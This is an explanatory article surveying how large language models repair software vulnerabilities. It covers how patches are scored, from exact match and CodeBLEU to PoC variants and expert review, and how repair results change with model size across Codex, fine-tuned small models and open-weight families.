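# Vulnerability repair by large language models and how it changes with model size

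## What vulnerability repair is, how patches are scored and what model size means

Vulnerability repair means changing a program's source code so that attackers can no longer exploit a flaw in it. The change is called a patch. Programmers have written most security patches by hand, but researchers have been building tools to automate parts of the job since at least 2006. The newer tools use large language models (LLMs), which learn from large collections of text and code and can then write code on request. Anyone who relies on such a tool needs to know how often its patches are correct and whether paying for a larger model gets them better patches. Published answers vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a correct patch and partly because they often don't know how large the models they use are.

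### Vulnerabilities and their identifiers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone read data they should not see, alter it, or stop a system from working. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as one or more weaknesses in a product whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a bug with no security impact should not count. The fix is usually a change to the code, though NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's vulnerability database, says it can also be changing a specification or removing a feature.

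Research on vulnerability repair often uses two naming schemes. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) names one publicly disclosed vulnerability in one product, while a CWE identifier (Common Weakness Enumeration) names a type of weakness. MITRE's *About CWE* describes CWE as a community-developed list of common software and hardware weaknesses, and OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* also distinguishes these types from individual vulnerabilities. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads, lists it as an example. The software accepted a length that did not match the data, read past the end of a buffer, and returned memory that could include private keys. Researchers use CVE records to find the historical fix for a flaw, and CWE labels to sort test cases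 or give a model a hint.

### Finding the cause, writing the patch, checking it

*SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 repair tools, divides repair into three steps: analyzing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating the patch. Analysis is hard because the lines that contain the flaw may differ from the lines that need to change, and both may be far from where the program crashes. Developers usually find memory errors with a sanitizer, a tool that instruments a program to report such errors as it runs. MITRE notes that a sanitizer reports the error, not the original mistake that caused it. An earlier study cited in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) found that the fix was inside a function on the crash stack (the chain of function calls active at the crash) in roughly 60% of cases. In the rest, a tool that edits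 only the code shown in the crash report edits the wrong place. The likely result is a symptom fix, a patch that stops the reported crash but leaves the underlying defect.

The measurements depend on how patches are checked. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same short title, say a valid patch must fix the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs and preserve what the program did before. They also point out that tools for ordinary bugs typically start from a test suite, while a vulnerability repair tool often has only a single proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers the flaw. A PoC shows one thing the program must not do, but not what it should do instead. Human patches are also an imperfect guide. Li and colleagues cite a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing another.

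People use language models to repair vulnerabilities in two ways. In the simpler one, a person or script prompts the model with the vulnerable code and perhaps a bug report, and the model's single answer is the patch. The other way is to use an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search and read the whole project, edit the code, build and test it, read any compiler errors and try again. The software that supplies the agent's tools, prompts and workflow is called the scaffold. Some systems combine features of both. Meta, which released the AutoPatchBench benchmark in 2025, also published a basic patch generator that sends the model every function on the crash stack, builds the patched code, runs the crashing input, and returns any error message to the model for another attempt.

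Agents can check a patch as part of writing it. Wang and colleagues' own agent, Kumushi, stops the first time a patch builds, survives the PoC and passes the project's tests. When an agent stops this way, its patch has already passed those checks, so an evaluator learns little about the repair's quality by running them again.

### An example with three patches

An invented example is a function that adds up the first `count` bytes of a message. The array `data` holds `len` bytes, and the sender chooses `count`.

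```c
int add_bytes(const unsigned char *data, int len, int count)
{
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        sum += data[i];
    return sum;
}
```

If the sender claims more bytes than the message contains, the loop reads past the end of the array. The PoC is an 8-byte message with a `count` of 100. Suppose the maintainers fixed the function by adding one line at the top, `if (count > len) return -1;`, and that three other patches are up for judgment:

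- Patch A adds `if (count == 100) return -1;`. It blocks the PoC but not a `count` of 101.
- Patch B replaces the whole body with `return 0;`. Nothing reads past the array because nothing reads the array.
- Patch C adds `if (len < count) return -1;`, which is the maintainers' check with its sides swapped.

Only C is a repair.

### Scores, from weakest to strongest

The scores that take the least computation compare the generated code with the human fix without running it. Exact match accepts a patch only if it is identical to the reference. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (2025) uses a common variant that counts a success if any of one, three or five candidates matches. Exact match rejects Patch C and every other correct patch that differs from the maintainer's. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair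 Framework* (2025) gives a similar example, in which swapping the two sides of a comparison reduces the score to zero.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, gives partial credit. It splits both texts into tokens (words, numbers and symbols) and measures what share of the generated runs of one, two, three and four tokens also occur in the reference. With $p_n$ for the share at length $n$ and $BP$ for a penalty on short outputs,

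$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

For the single added line in the example, Patch A has shares of 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7, which give a score of 0.53. Patch C has shares of 9/10, 5/9, 3/8 and 2/7, which give 0.48. Patch A is useless and Patch C is correct, but Patch A scores higher because it keeps more of the maintainers' word order.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to fix this with a code-specific score. It is a weighted sum of four parts: ordinary BLEU, a version that gives keywords more weight, the overlap between syntax trees, and the overlap between data flows (which variables feed which others). On three code-writing tasks, none of them vulnerability repair, it correlated better with programmers' ratings than BLEU or exact match did. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, showed a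 serious problem with using it for vulnerabilities by submitting each vulnerable function, unchanged, as its own fix. Over 203 real C and C++ functions, the unchanged copies scored 0.775, while the three models they tested scored between 0.46 and 0.68. A security fix usually changes only a line or two, so CodeBLEU on a whole function mostly measures code that didn't need to change.

Nepal and colleagues also tried scoring only the edited lines. This is an improvement in that an unchanged copy gets zero, but a function that only returns 0 (in effect, Patch B) averaged 0.22, about the same as the models' real attempts. Researchers still use text scores mainly because there is no alternative at scale. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), no published C/C++ repair benchmark has runnable exploits in numbers comparable to the large collections of historical fixes.

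The next test, only slightly stricter, is whether a patch compiles, and all three example patches do. A patch can also fail to compile for reasons that have little to do with the model. When Nepal and colleagues compiled functions in isolation from their projects, they traced about 64% of the failures to missing context, the test setup or damage in the dataset. Changing one compiler flag multiplied the compile rate of identical patches by 1.8 to 2.7. When they fed compiler errors back to a small model for three rounds, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the newly compiling outputs had discarded the function.

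A regression test is a test the project already had. Evaluators rerun it to check that the patch hasn't broken anything. Maintainers wrote it before they knew about the flaw, so it may never run the code that the patch changes. For example, if the only existing test for `add_bytes` checks that an empty message gives zero, Patch B passes.

The most common score in current work is the PoC pass rate, the share of tasks in which the original PoC no longer works after the patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) runs each PoC ten times because some flaws trigger only occasionally. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a two-sided version: the PoC must work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. This rules out a PoC that stopped working for an unrelated reason, but it does not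 rule out A or B. All 23 patches in that paper's trial passed, according to a log that the agent wrote itself. Nobody reran the checks, and the paper does not treat the result as a measure of correctness.

Evaluators can also look for PoC variants, which are other inputs that reach the same flaw. The usual method is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Patch A fails this test. The number of real patches that fail depends on how hard evaluators search. In Wang and colleagues' tests, twelve hours of fuzzing per bug caught 21 of the 174 patches (12%) by OpenAI's coding agent Codex that had passed all earlier checks. In *P2Patch* (2026), a system deliberately attacked each accepted patch, across 101 vulnerabilities, and found a way around it in 41% of runs. The two figures come from different bugs and tools, but both are lower bounds because a search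 can miss variants that exist.

Patch B passes even this. Catching it takes semantic validation, a check that the patched program still behaves correctly on harmless inputs. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the program's outputs with those of a copy that carries a trusted fix. It found that PoC-only scoring inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. Meta also compares internal values such as local variables. Shen and colleagues object that two equally correct programs can differ internally, so this comparison could reject good patches. In Meta's own trial, it accepted bad ones instead. Twelve of 44 patches passed the comparison, but security experts accepted only five of the twelve. The comparison did not reject any patch that the experts approved. Both methods need a correct reference fix and can detect only differences that the chosen inputs bring out. In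 the example, Patch A would pass unless someone tried a genuine 100-byte message.

A developer's test is one that the maintainers added with their own fix to check how the repaired code should behave. Le and colleagues show its value with a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on certain mixes of argument types. The maintainers' patch kept the function working for a number mixed with a numeric string, while a more defensive patch raised an error. Both stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but only the maintainers' patch passed the test added with the fix. Such tests exist only where maintainers wrote them, and they can be too narrow. For example, a patch to `add_bytes` that summed only the bytes present, instead of returning -1, would be safe and arguably reasonable but would fail a developer's test that expects -1.

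Expert review comes last because a person can consider things that no test encodes, such as whether other functions trust the same `count` and the check belongs where the program first reads the message. Wang and colleagues had three graduate students in software security judge each patch without knowing which tool had produced it. Kumushi and Codex scored about the same on the automatic checks, at 85.4% and 86.0%. Of the patches that passed, the reviewers judged 84.9% of Kumushi's and 77.8% of Codex's to be root-cause fixes, a difference that is not statistically significant. On the 144 bugs that both tools had patched, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties, and that difference is statistically significant. Review is slow, at about 16 minutes per patch by an estimate Wang and colleagues cite. Reviewers also disagree and make mistakes, which is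 why three of them voted. Even so, Li and colleagues found some manual checking in 56 of the 79 repair papers they surveyed.

For the example, suppose the developer's test sends a message that claims one byte too many and expects -1.

| Score | Patch A: blocks one input | Patch B: deletes the feature | Patch C: checks the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| BLEU-4 on the added line | 0.53 | 0 | 0.48 |
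| Compiles | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Regression test (empty message) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Original PoC | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| PoC variants | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless inputs | Pass, unless a valid 100-byte message is among them | Fail | Pass |
| Developer's test | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Expert review | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The order from weak to strong is only rough, because PoC variants test whether the flaw is gone, harmless inputs test whether the program still works, and a patch can pass either test and fail the other. Hu and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it has passed whatever security checks the evaluator ran. The term is useful because passing those checks doesn't prove that the patch is correct.

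### What model size means

Model size is the number of parameters in a model. Parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts and the model uses to compute every output. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can count them, and the model's name often includes the count. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) mentions CodeT5-60M and InCoder-6B, which have 60 million and 6 billion parameters. A model with more parameters can store more patterns from its training data, but it needs more memory and computation at every step.

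Many recent models have two relevant parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. These mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines roughly how much computation each token takes. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore larger than an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

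Vendors of the leading commercial models publish neither count. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety, and large vendors have generally kept model sizes secret since. Buyers instead see a size tier, a vendor's label for larger and smaller versions of a model, such as full, mini and nano, or Pro and Flash. Tiers show the size order of one vendor's models at a given time, but not how far apart two versions are, whether they differ in anything besides size, or how one company's mini compares with another's.

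Several things that vary along with model size are easy to mistake for it, including model generation. A newer model has newer training data and methods, and may beat an older, larger one. Le and colleagues compared the Anthropic models Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 is a change of generation, but the step to Opus 4.7 changes both generation and tier, so a gain there can't be attributed to size.

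Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Shen and colleagues fixed it at medium for every model, but many comparisons leave it at each vendor's default. The number of attempts a model gets can similarly affect its results. In Meta's trial, Llama 4 Maverick produced 44 of its 73 patches on the first attempt and was still producing new ones on the tenth.

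The scaffold also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in a research tool called PatchAgent and in Codex, and got patches that passed all the automatic checks for 72% and 86% of bugs, respectively. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of their tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 47.9% in OpenHands, an open-source one. The prompt matters too. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test each project, its PoC pass rate on C and C++ code rose from 72% to 92%. Showing it a readable PoC for Go programs raised the rate from 69% to 95%. Any of these effects could hide a real difference between a large model and a small one.

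A clean test of model size would therefore use models from one family, with the same training data, training method and generation, and with published parameter counts. Every model would get the same scaffold, prompt, PoC and reasoning effort. Giving every model the same number of attempts would measure what the extra parameters contribute. A small model is cheaper and can try more often for the same money, so giving every model the same budget would instead measure which is the better purchase. The models should not have been able to see the fixes in training, because a larger model might otherwise win with memorized patches, which are generated patches so close to the historical fix that the model may be reproducing it from its training data. The score should come from the lower half of the table above, over enough tasks and repeated runs to tell a difference from noise.

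Nepal and colleagues' study compares two models from the same family, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, using identical prompts and sampling. The larger model's scores differed only slightly from the smaller one's. The compile rate fell from 3.45% to 3.32%, CodeBLEU rose from 0.662 to 0.675, and the score on edited lines fell from 0.235 to 0.211. The third model, CodeGen, has only 350 million parameters, yet it ranked first on compile rate and edited lines and last on CodeBLEU. Because it belongs to another family, the effect of its size can't be separated from other differences in how it was built. These results don't show that size is irrelevant to repair, because nobody ran an exploit against any of the 9,135 patches.

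## The first measurements, 2021 to 2023: Codex and small fine-tuned models

Early studies of vulnerability repair by language models took one of two approaches. Some researchers prompted large, general code-writing models for a patch and then ran the patched program, which limited them to about 120 short test programs and a dozen real bugs. Others fine-tuned much smaller models, continuing their training on several thousand past vulnerability fixes. They could test on far more bugs but mostly scored patches by comparing text. Both groups tested models of several sizes, but neither designed its experiments to isolate the effect of size.

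### Prompting general models

In August 2021, OpenAI announced Codex, a family of models that continued whatever code was in the prompt. The company later reused the name for its coding agent. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues tested three versions of the original Codex, whose sizes they did not know. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no special training in repair. They also tested two Jurassic-1 models from AI21, J1-jumbo (178 billion parameters) and J1-large (7.8 billion), and the open model PolyCoder (2.7 billion). The researchers trained a seventh model themselves, gpt2-csrc (774 million), on C and C++ code from popular Debian Linux packages.

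In the first experiment, Codex wrote the vulnerable programs as well as the patches. The researchers asked it for a C function that multiplies two numbers and returns the result as text, and for a Python function that removes an email address from a database. Codex often reserved too little memory for the text, and it sometimes built the database query so that an attacker could insert commands. This produced 95 distinct vulnerable programs in C and 22 in Python. Each repair prompt contained the vulnerable function as a comment and the warning from CodeQL, a tool that looks for security flaws without running the code. Codex then rewrote the function. Of 58,500 attempts, 3,688 passed both the unit tests, which checked that the function worked, and CodeQL's security check.

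Codex was better at writing these functions from scratch than at repairing them. When it started from scratch, 4.4% of its C programs and 93.6% of its Python programs were both working and safe. When the prompt included the faulty version, the figures were 1.0% and 29.1%. One plausible reason is that a model trained to continue code will also repeat the bugs in it.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote seven short programs in C and Python, each with one common weakness, and tried all the models with five kinds of prompt. The prompts ranged from one that omitted the vulnerable code and gave no hint to one that kept the code as a comment and added CodeQL's message. Of 10,000 attempts, 2,796 passed both checks. Pearce and colleagues report that the models together repaired 100% of the synthetic and hand-written scenarios, but for the hand-written programs this means only that each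 got at least one working patch in about 1,400 attempts.

The fuller prompts worked better here because they gave the models details they needed to keep the program working. With the fullest prompt, 52.5% of the patches that compiled were safe and working, compared with 40.2% for the barest. For example, when the prompt left out the old code for a web page that greets the user by name, a model wrote a safe greeting but dropped the paragraph tags around it, since nothing in the prompt mentioned them, and the functional test failed.

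The third experiment used twelve historical vulnerabilities in three C libraries (Libtiff, Libxml2 and Libjpeg-turbo). The researchers chose bugs that had a proof of concept, a human fix confined to one file, and a reasonable set of regression tests. The largest file had 15,700 lines, far more than the models could take in, so each prompt held only the file's defined constants and the code from the start of the function to the faulty line. If that was still too long, the researchers cut lines from the top. They took the location of the fault from the developers' patch, so the models didn't have to find it, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

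A patch passed if the PoC no longer triggered a sanitizer and the project's regression tests still succeeded. Only 982 of 19,600 attempts (5%) passed, covering eight of the twelve bugs. ExtractFix, an earlier repair tool that does not use a language model, had fixed ten of the twelve. The models did worst where the fix needed a lot of new code.

For each bug, Pearce and colleagues then read each model's highest-confidence passing patch. They judged 14 of the 38 patches reasonable or equivalent to the human fix, and those 14 covered six bugs. One rejected patch changed a Libxml2 function that should compare a closing tag with the name of the element it closes. Codex's version instead compared the input with a slightly earlier part of the same input. This stopped the crash, and no regression test caught the new error.

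| Model | Parameters | Passing patches reviewed | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-cushman-001) | Not published | 8 | 4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-001) | Not published | 7 | 4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | Not published | 7 | 4 |
| J1-large | 7.8 billion | 5 | 1 |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 6 | 1 |
| gpt2-csrc | 774 million | 5 | 0 |

The models differed little on the automatic checks, with the smallest producing a passing patch for five bugs and the best for eight. Human review separated Codex from the others much more clearly, although the numbers are small.

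Some of the successes may also have been memorized patches. The researchers could search only their own model's training data, where they found the human fix for one of the Libtiff bugs. They suspected that the commercial models had benefited in the same way.

### Training small models on past fixes

The main obstacle to fine-tuning was a lack of data. *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021) points out that deep learning often needs hundreds of thousands of examples, while collections of confirmed vulnerabilities had a few thousand. Its model, VRepair, was trained first on ordinary bug fixes and then on vulnerability fixes. In *VulRepair* (2022), Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues instead started from CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters that had already been trained on millions of functions in eight programming languages.

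VulRepair was fine-tuned and tested on 8,482 C and C++ fixes merged from two existing collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes. The model received a vulnerable function with its CWE label and markers around the lines to change, and wrote the replacement code. It reproduced the human fix for 745 of the 1,706 test functions (44%), compared with 31% for CodeBERT, another small model, and 23% for VRepair.

These percentages are exact-match scores of the kind that accepts a match from any of several candidates. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair*, give the formula for $n$ functions, where $c_i^1, \dots, c_i^K$ are the model's $K$ candidates for function $i$ and $y_i$ is the human fix:

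$$\text{Accuracy@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i \in \{c_i^1, \dots, c_i^K\}\,\right]$$

The VulRepair experiments used $K = 50$, so a score of 44% means that the human fix was among the model's 50 candidates for 44% of the functions. The model's first answer may have been right less often, and an analyst without the human fix would still have to pick the right candidate.

Exact match would reject a correct patch that Codex wrote for one of Pearce and colleagues' Libtiff bugs. The developers changed the condition `count >= 4` to `count > 4`, and Codex changed it to `count >= 5`, which is equivalent for whole numbers. Exact match favors a fine-tuned model over a general one because the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples of how the maintainers write. That may partly explain a more recent result in *Two Views, One Fix*, where the fine-tuned model GraphT5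 had more exact matches than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the merged Big-Vul and CVEfixes data. Gemini had the most on another dataset, PrimeVul.

The best-known size comparison from this work is *An Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models of Code* (September 2023), in which Huang, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on ordinary bugs, vulnerabilities and JavaScript errors. They reported that UniXcoder, with 125 million parameters, "matched or even surpassed" CodeT5, with 220 million, and concluded that people need not pick the largest model available. UniXcoder's lead was clearest on ordinary Java bugs, where it correctly fixed 57 to CodeT5's 49 in one test set and 46 to 33 in another. CodeT5 was slightly ahead on vulnerabilities, with 64.71% against 63.77%, a difference of 16 functions out of 1,706. A version of UniXcoder with extra training on C and C++ code tied with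 CodeT5 on vulnerabilities.

The training setup mattered far more than the choice between CodeT5 and UniXcoder. Huang and colleagues used the same CodeT5 model and data as VulRepair, but they simplified how the model marks its edits, changed how they picked the best saved version of the model, and combined several saved versions. The score rose from 44.67% to 64.71%. This 20-point gain, with no change in model size, is about 20 times the gap between the two models.

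Both models struggled with fixes that required edits in several places. CodeT5 matched the human patch for 75% of vulnerabilities that needed an edit in one place, 31% of those that needed five, and 5% of those that needed ten or more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CodeT5's accuracy also fell from 56.8% to 30.9% on functions longer than 500 tokens.

### Duplicates, wrong labels and unseen code

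Most of these scores were far too high. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) noticed, while replicating the VulRepair results, that the models made repairs that depended on information found only in the fixed code. This happened because the merged dataset held many fixes twice, as Big-Vul and CVEfixes draw on the same public vulnerability records. Even after Yadav and Wilson removed repeats within the test set, 796 of the remaining 1,615 test functions also appeared in the training set.

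They retrained four models without the duplicates, six times each with different random seeds, and averaged the results. They first removed the shared functions from the training set, then repeated the experiment removing them from the test set instead. They also removed copies that differed only in their CWE label. In a further test, they first trained the models on a large set of ordinary bug fixes, as VRepair's developers had done.

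| Data and training | CodeT5 (220 million) | UniXcoder (125 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Duplicates removed from training set | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Duplicates removed from test set | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Relabeled copies also removed from test set | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Same data, bug fixes first, 1 candidate | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| Same data, bug fixes first, 50 candidates | 18.7% | 26.1% |

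*All rows except the fifth allow 50 candidates.*

CodeT5 and the smaller UniXcoder look equal on the original data. Without the duplicates, CodeT5 is ahead, which suggests that UniXcoder had caught up mainly by repeating fixes it had already seen. Prior training on bug fixes closes the gap when each model is allowed one candidate fix, and puts UniXcoder well ahead when each is allowed 50. CodeT5 did slightly worse with 50 candidates than with five, and Yadav and Wilson could not explain why. Because the ranking changes so much between these tests, it is hard to attribute either model's lead to its size.

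Random variation between runs is much larger than Huang and colleagues' one-point gap. Across six runs on the original data, CodeT5's score ranged from 35% to 43% and UniXcoder's from 35% to 45%.

Many labels were still inaccurate after duplicates were removed. Yadav and Wilson checked 68 of the remaining test samples by hand, covering eight of the ten types on a list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Only 30 had an accurate label, 38 contained enough code to understand the flaw and its repair, and 21 met both conditions. Some code changes in the dataset had nothing to do with the vulnerability, because developers often bundle several changes into one update. A model can then score an exact match only by reproducing an irrelevant edit. The sample is small, but many published scores are based on this dataset, which had received a quality badge from the Association for Computing Machinery that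 requires an independent audit.

Fine-tuned models also do worse on code unlike their training data. In *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Khan, Garg and Tang (2025) trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 on one dataset at a time and tested them on six. Scores dropped noticeably on unfamiliar datasets but stayed high when the programming language was the same. One same-language pair weakens the second finding because its two datasets are probably almost the same. They are yearly editions of a C collection with identical row counts, and CodeT5 got identical scores on them to four decimal places. The study scored patches with CodeBLEU, which can be high for unrepaired code, so the drop between datasets is more informative than the scores themselves.

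### What the early results show about size

Codex did best in Pearce and colleagues' study, but without the sizes of the versions tested, the result can't show how parameter count affected repair. The researchers suggested that Codex may have made better use of the comments in the prompts because it was built on GPT-3, which had learned from a great deal of English text. The two Jurassic-1 models would have allowed a better test of size, since they come from one family and differ in size by a factor of 23. However, AI21's usage limits halved the number of attempts, and the researchers tested only the smaller model on real bugs.

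The fine-tuning studies cover too narrow a range of model sizes to show how repair changes with size. Their largest model had less than twice the parameters of their smallest, and the models also differed in design and training data. A 125-million-parameter model performed about as well as a 220-million-parameter one, but that is little evidence of how models with billions of parameters would perform.

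The clearest evidence on model size from this period comes from ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, who fine-tuned several sizes of the same models on Java bugs. CodeGen fixed 23 bugs with 350 million parameters, 32 with 2 billion and 38 with 6 billion. InCoder fixed 27 with 1 billion and 41 with 6 billion. On a second set of bugs the gains were smaller, and CodeGen's 2-billion and 6-billion versions tied. Larger models within a family usually did better, but training could outweigh size. Huang and colleagues' UniXcoder fixed 57 bugs from the first set, 16 more than the 6-billion-parameter InCoder. Much of that lead probably came from their training setup, because CodeT5 also did better in their study, fixing 49 bugs compared with 30 in Jiang and colleagues' study.

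## Open-weight model families with published parameter counts

The CodeGen and InCoder comparisons stopped at 6 billion parameters. Researchers have since tested repair with open-weight models of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Only some of their comparisons are between different-sized models from the same family, and these come closest to isolating the effect of size.

### Repairing ordinary bugs

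Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, tested four models with between 7 billion and 33 billion parameters on bugs with no particular link to security. Each model received the function that contained the bug and wrote up to 200 candidate fixes. The researchers ran the tests on these fixes and manually compared those that passed with the human fix. DeepSeek-Coder, the largest model, has 4.7 times as many parameters as CodeLlama, the smallest. It made the most correct fixes in every collection of bugs, but its lead varied a lot. On bugs from Java projects, it made 94 correct fixes, 27% more than CodeLlama's 74. On student exercises and programming-contest entries, it made 508 to CodeLlama's 206.

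DeepSeek-Coder's lead on Java projects depended on the number of candidates per bug. About 77% of its correct fixes appeared among the first 30 candidates, while CodeLlama and StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) each produced only one correct fix after that. At 30 candidates per bug, DeepSeek-Coder would have had about 72 correct fixes, CodeLlama 73 and StarCoder 85. But on the student and contest programs, DeepSeek-Coder built its large lead with only 30 candidates per bug.

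The choice of score matters just as much. In one of the Java collections, size seems to make no difference if fixes only have to pass the tests, since each of the four models had a passing fix for 63 to 69 of the 255 bugs. DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 13 billion parameters, both had 63, but a manual check found 44 of DeepSeek-Coder's fixes correct and 19 of Llama 2's.

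Llama 2 came last in every collection, behind the smaller CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. *How Small is Enough?* (Kusama, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models, both at 7 billion parameters, on 40 short programs with a one-line bug in each. Llama 2 fixed 23 of the Python versions and 6 of the Java versions, while CodeLlama fixed 37 and 30. So for these models, extra training on code helped more than nearly doubling the parameters.

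Smaller models also fixed some bugs that larger ones missed. In the other Java collection, which has 228 bugs, CodeLlama made 4 correct fixes that no other model made, StarCoder made 10, and DeepSeek-Coder made 19. Sun and colleagues suggest combining models of different sizes for this reason. Some of the unique fixes may be luck, though, since a model that samples its answers at random can miss a bug in one run and fix it in the next.

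Kusama and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models small enough for a home graphics card can repair code well. They gave each model 200 attempts per bug and counted the bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. Within a family, larger models usually fixed more bugs. GPT-Neo, from 2021, fixed 2 Python bugs with 125 million parameters and 6 with 2.7 billion. Llama 3.2, from 2024, fixed 28 with 1 billion and 35 with 3 billion. The difference between generations was larger. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 beat GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model with 20 billion parameters, which fixed 20.

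They also tested quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 8-bit weights, Qwen2.5-Coder fixed 28 bugs at 0.5 billion parameters, 38 at 3 billion, 39 at 7 billion and 38 at 14 billion. The test was too easy to separate the models with 3 billion or more parameters. The bugs have also been public since 2017, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

The four models tested with both 32-bit and 8-bit weights fixed an average of 0.25 fewer bugs at 8 bits. At 4 bits they fixed an average of 11.25 fewer, mostly because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 38 fixes to none. For a fixed amount of memory, model size hardly mattered on this test. Qwen2.5-Coder fixed 38 or 39 bugs in each of four versions that need between 6 and 7 gigabytes, which were 1.5 billion parameters at 32 bits, 3 billion at 16 bits, 7 billion at 8 bits and 14 billion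 at 4 bits.

### Repairing security flaws

There is less evidence on vulnerabilities. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had eight models write short Python programs for three sets of tasks, then asked each model to fix whatever CodeQL flagged in its own code. The model received either CodeQL's brief warning or a longer explanation by GPT-4o with suggested steps. The score is the share of all programs in which CodeQL still found the weakness that the task targets, so lower is better. The researchers included CodeLlama with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters to isolate the effect of size.

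The larger CodeLlama was not clearly better at repair. With GPT-4o's explanations, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its flaw rate by 26%, 13% and 30% on the three sets of tasks, and the 34-billion-parameter model cut its rate by 13%, 33% and 9%. The larger model finished with fewer flawed programs on two of the three sets, mainly because it had written fewer flawed ones to begin with.

These results all rest on small numbers. On the 121-task set where the larger model made the bigger cut, it removed four flaws and the smaller model removed three. The two models were also repairing different code, so the flaws in the larger model's programs may have been harder to fix. The score also doesn't measure whether the program still works, so a model could improve its score by deleting the risky feature, as Patch B does to `add_bytes`.

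The differences between model families were larger than the difference between the two CodeLlama models. On CyberSecEval, the set drawn from real open-source code, StarCoder2 (15 billion parameters) reduced its flaw rate by 48% when given only CodeQL's warning, compared with 11% for the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

A good explanation can lead to a much better patch. In one case, a program unpacked an archive into a folder without checking the archive's file paths. Given only CodeQL's warning, the model cleaned up the paths but still let files land outside the folder. Given the explanation, it added a check that rejected paths leading outside the folder. On average, explanations worked better than the warnings alone on two sets of tasks and slightly worse on CyberSecEval, where programs tend to have several weaknesses. Yan and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to follow long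 advice with many steps, though they did not check the quality of the explanations for CyberSecEval.

Each model also wrote its own explanations. GPT-4o, whose size is unpublished, did as well with these as before on two datasets. On one of those datasets, the flaw rate in code from Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from 24.0% to 27.1%.

Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with ordinary bugs, where advice helped the weaker models and hurt the strongest. They added an analysis of the bug, written by DeepSeek-Coder, to each prompt. On Python contest programs, CodeLlama's correct fixes rose from 15 to 60, while DeepSeek-Coder's own fell from 93 to 72. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Some of DeepSeek-Coder's analyses were wrong, and a wrong analysis can mislead a model that would have found the fix alone,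 whereas Yan and colleagues checked 160 of GPT-4o's explanations from the other two sets and judged over 98% correct and usable. A size comparison can also depend heavily on the prompt, since DeepSeek-Coder fixed six times as many contest bugs as CodeLlama without the analysis and only 1.2 times as many with it.

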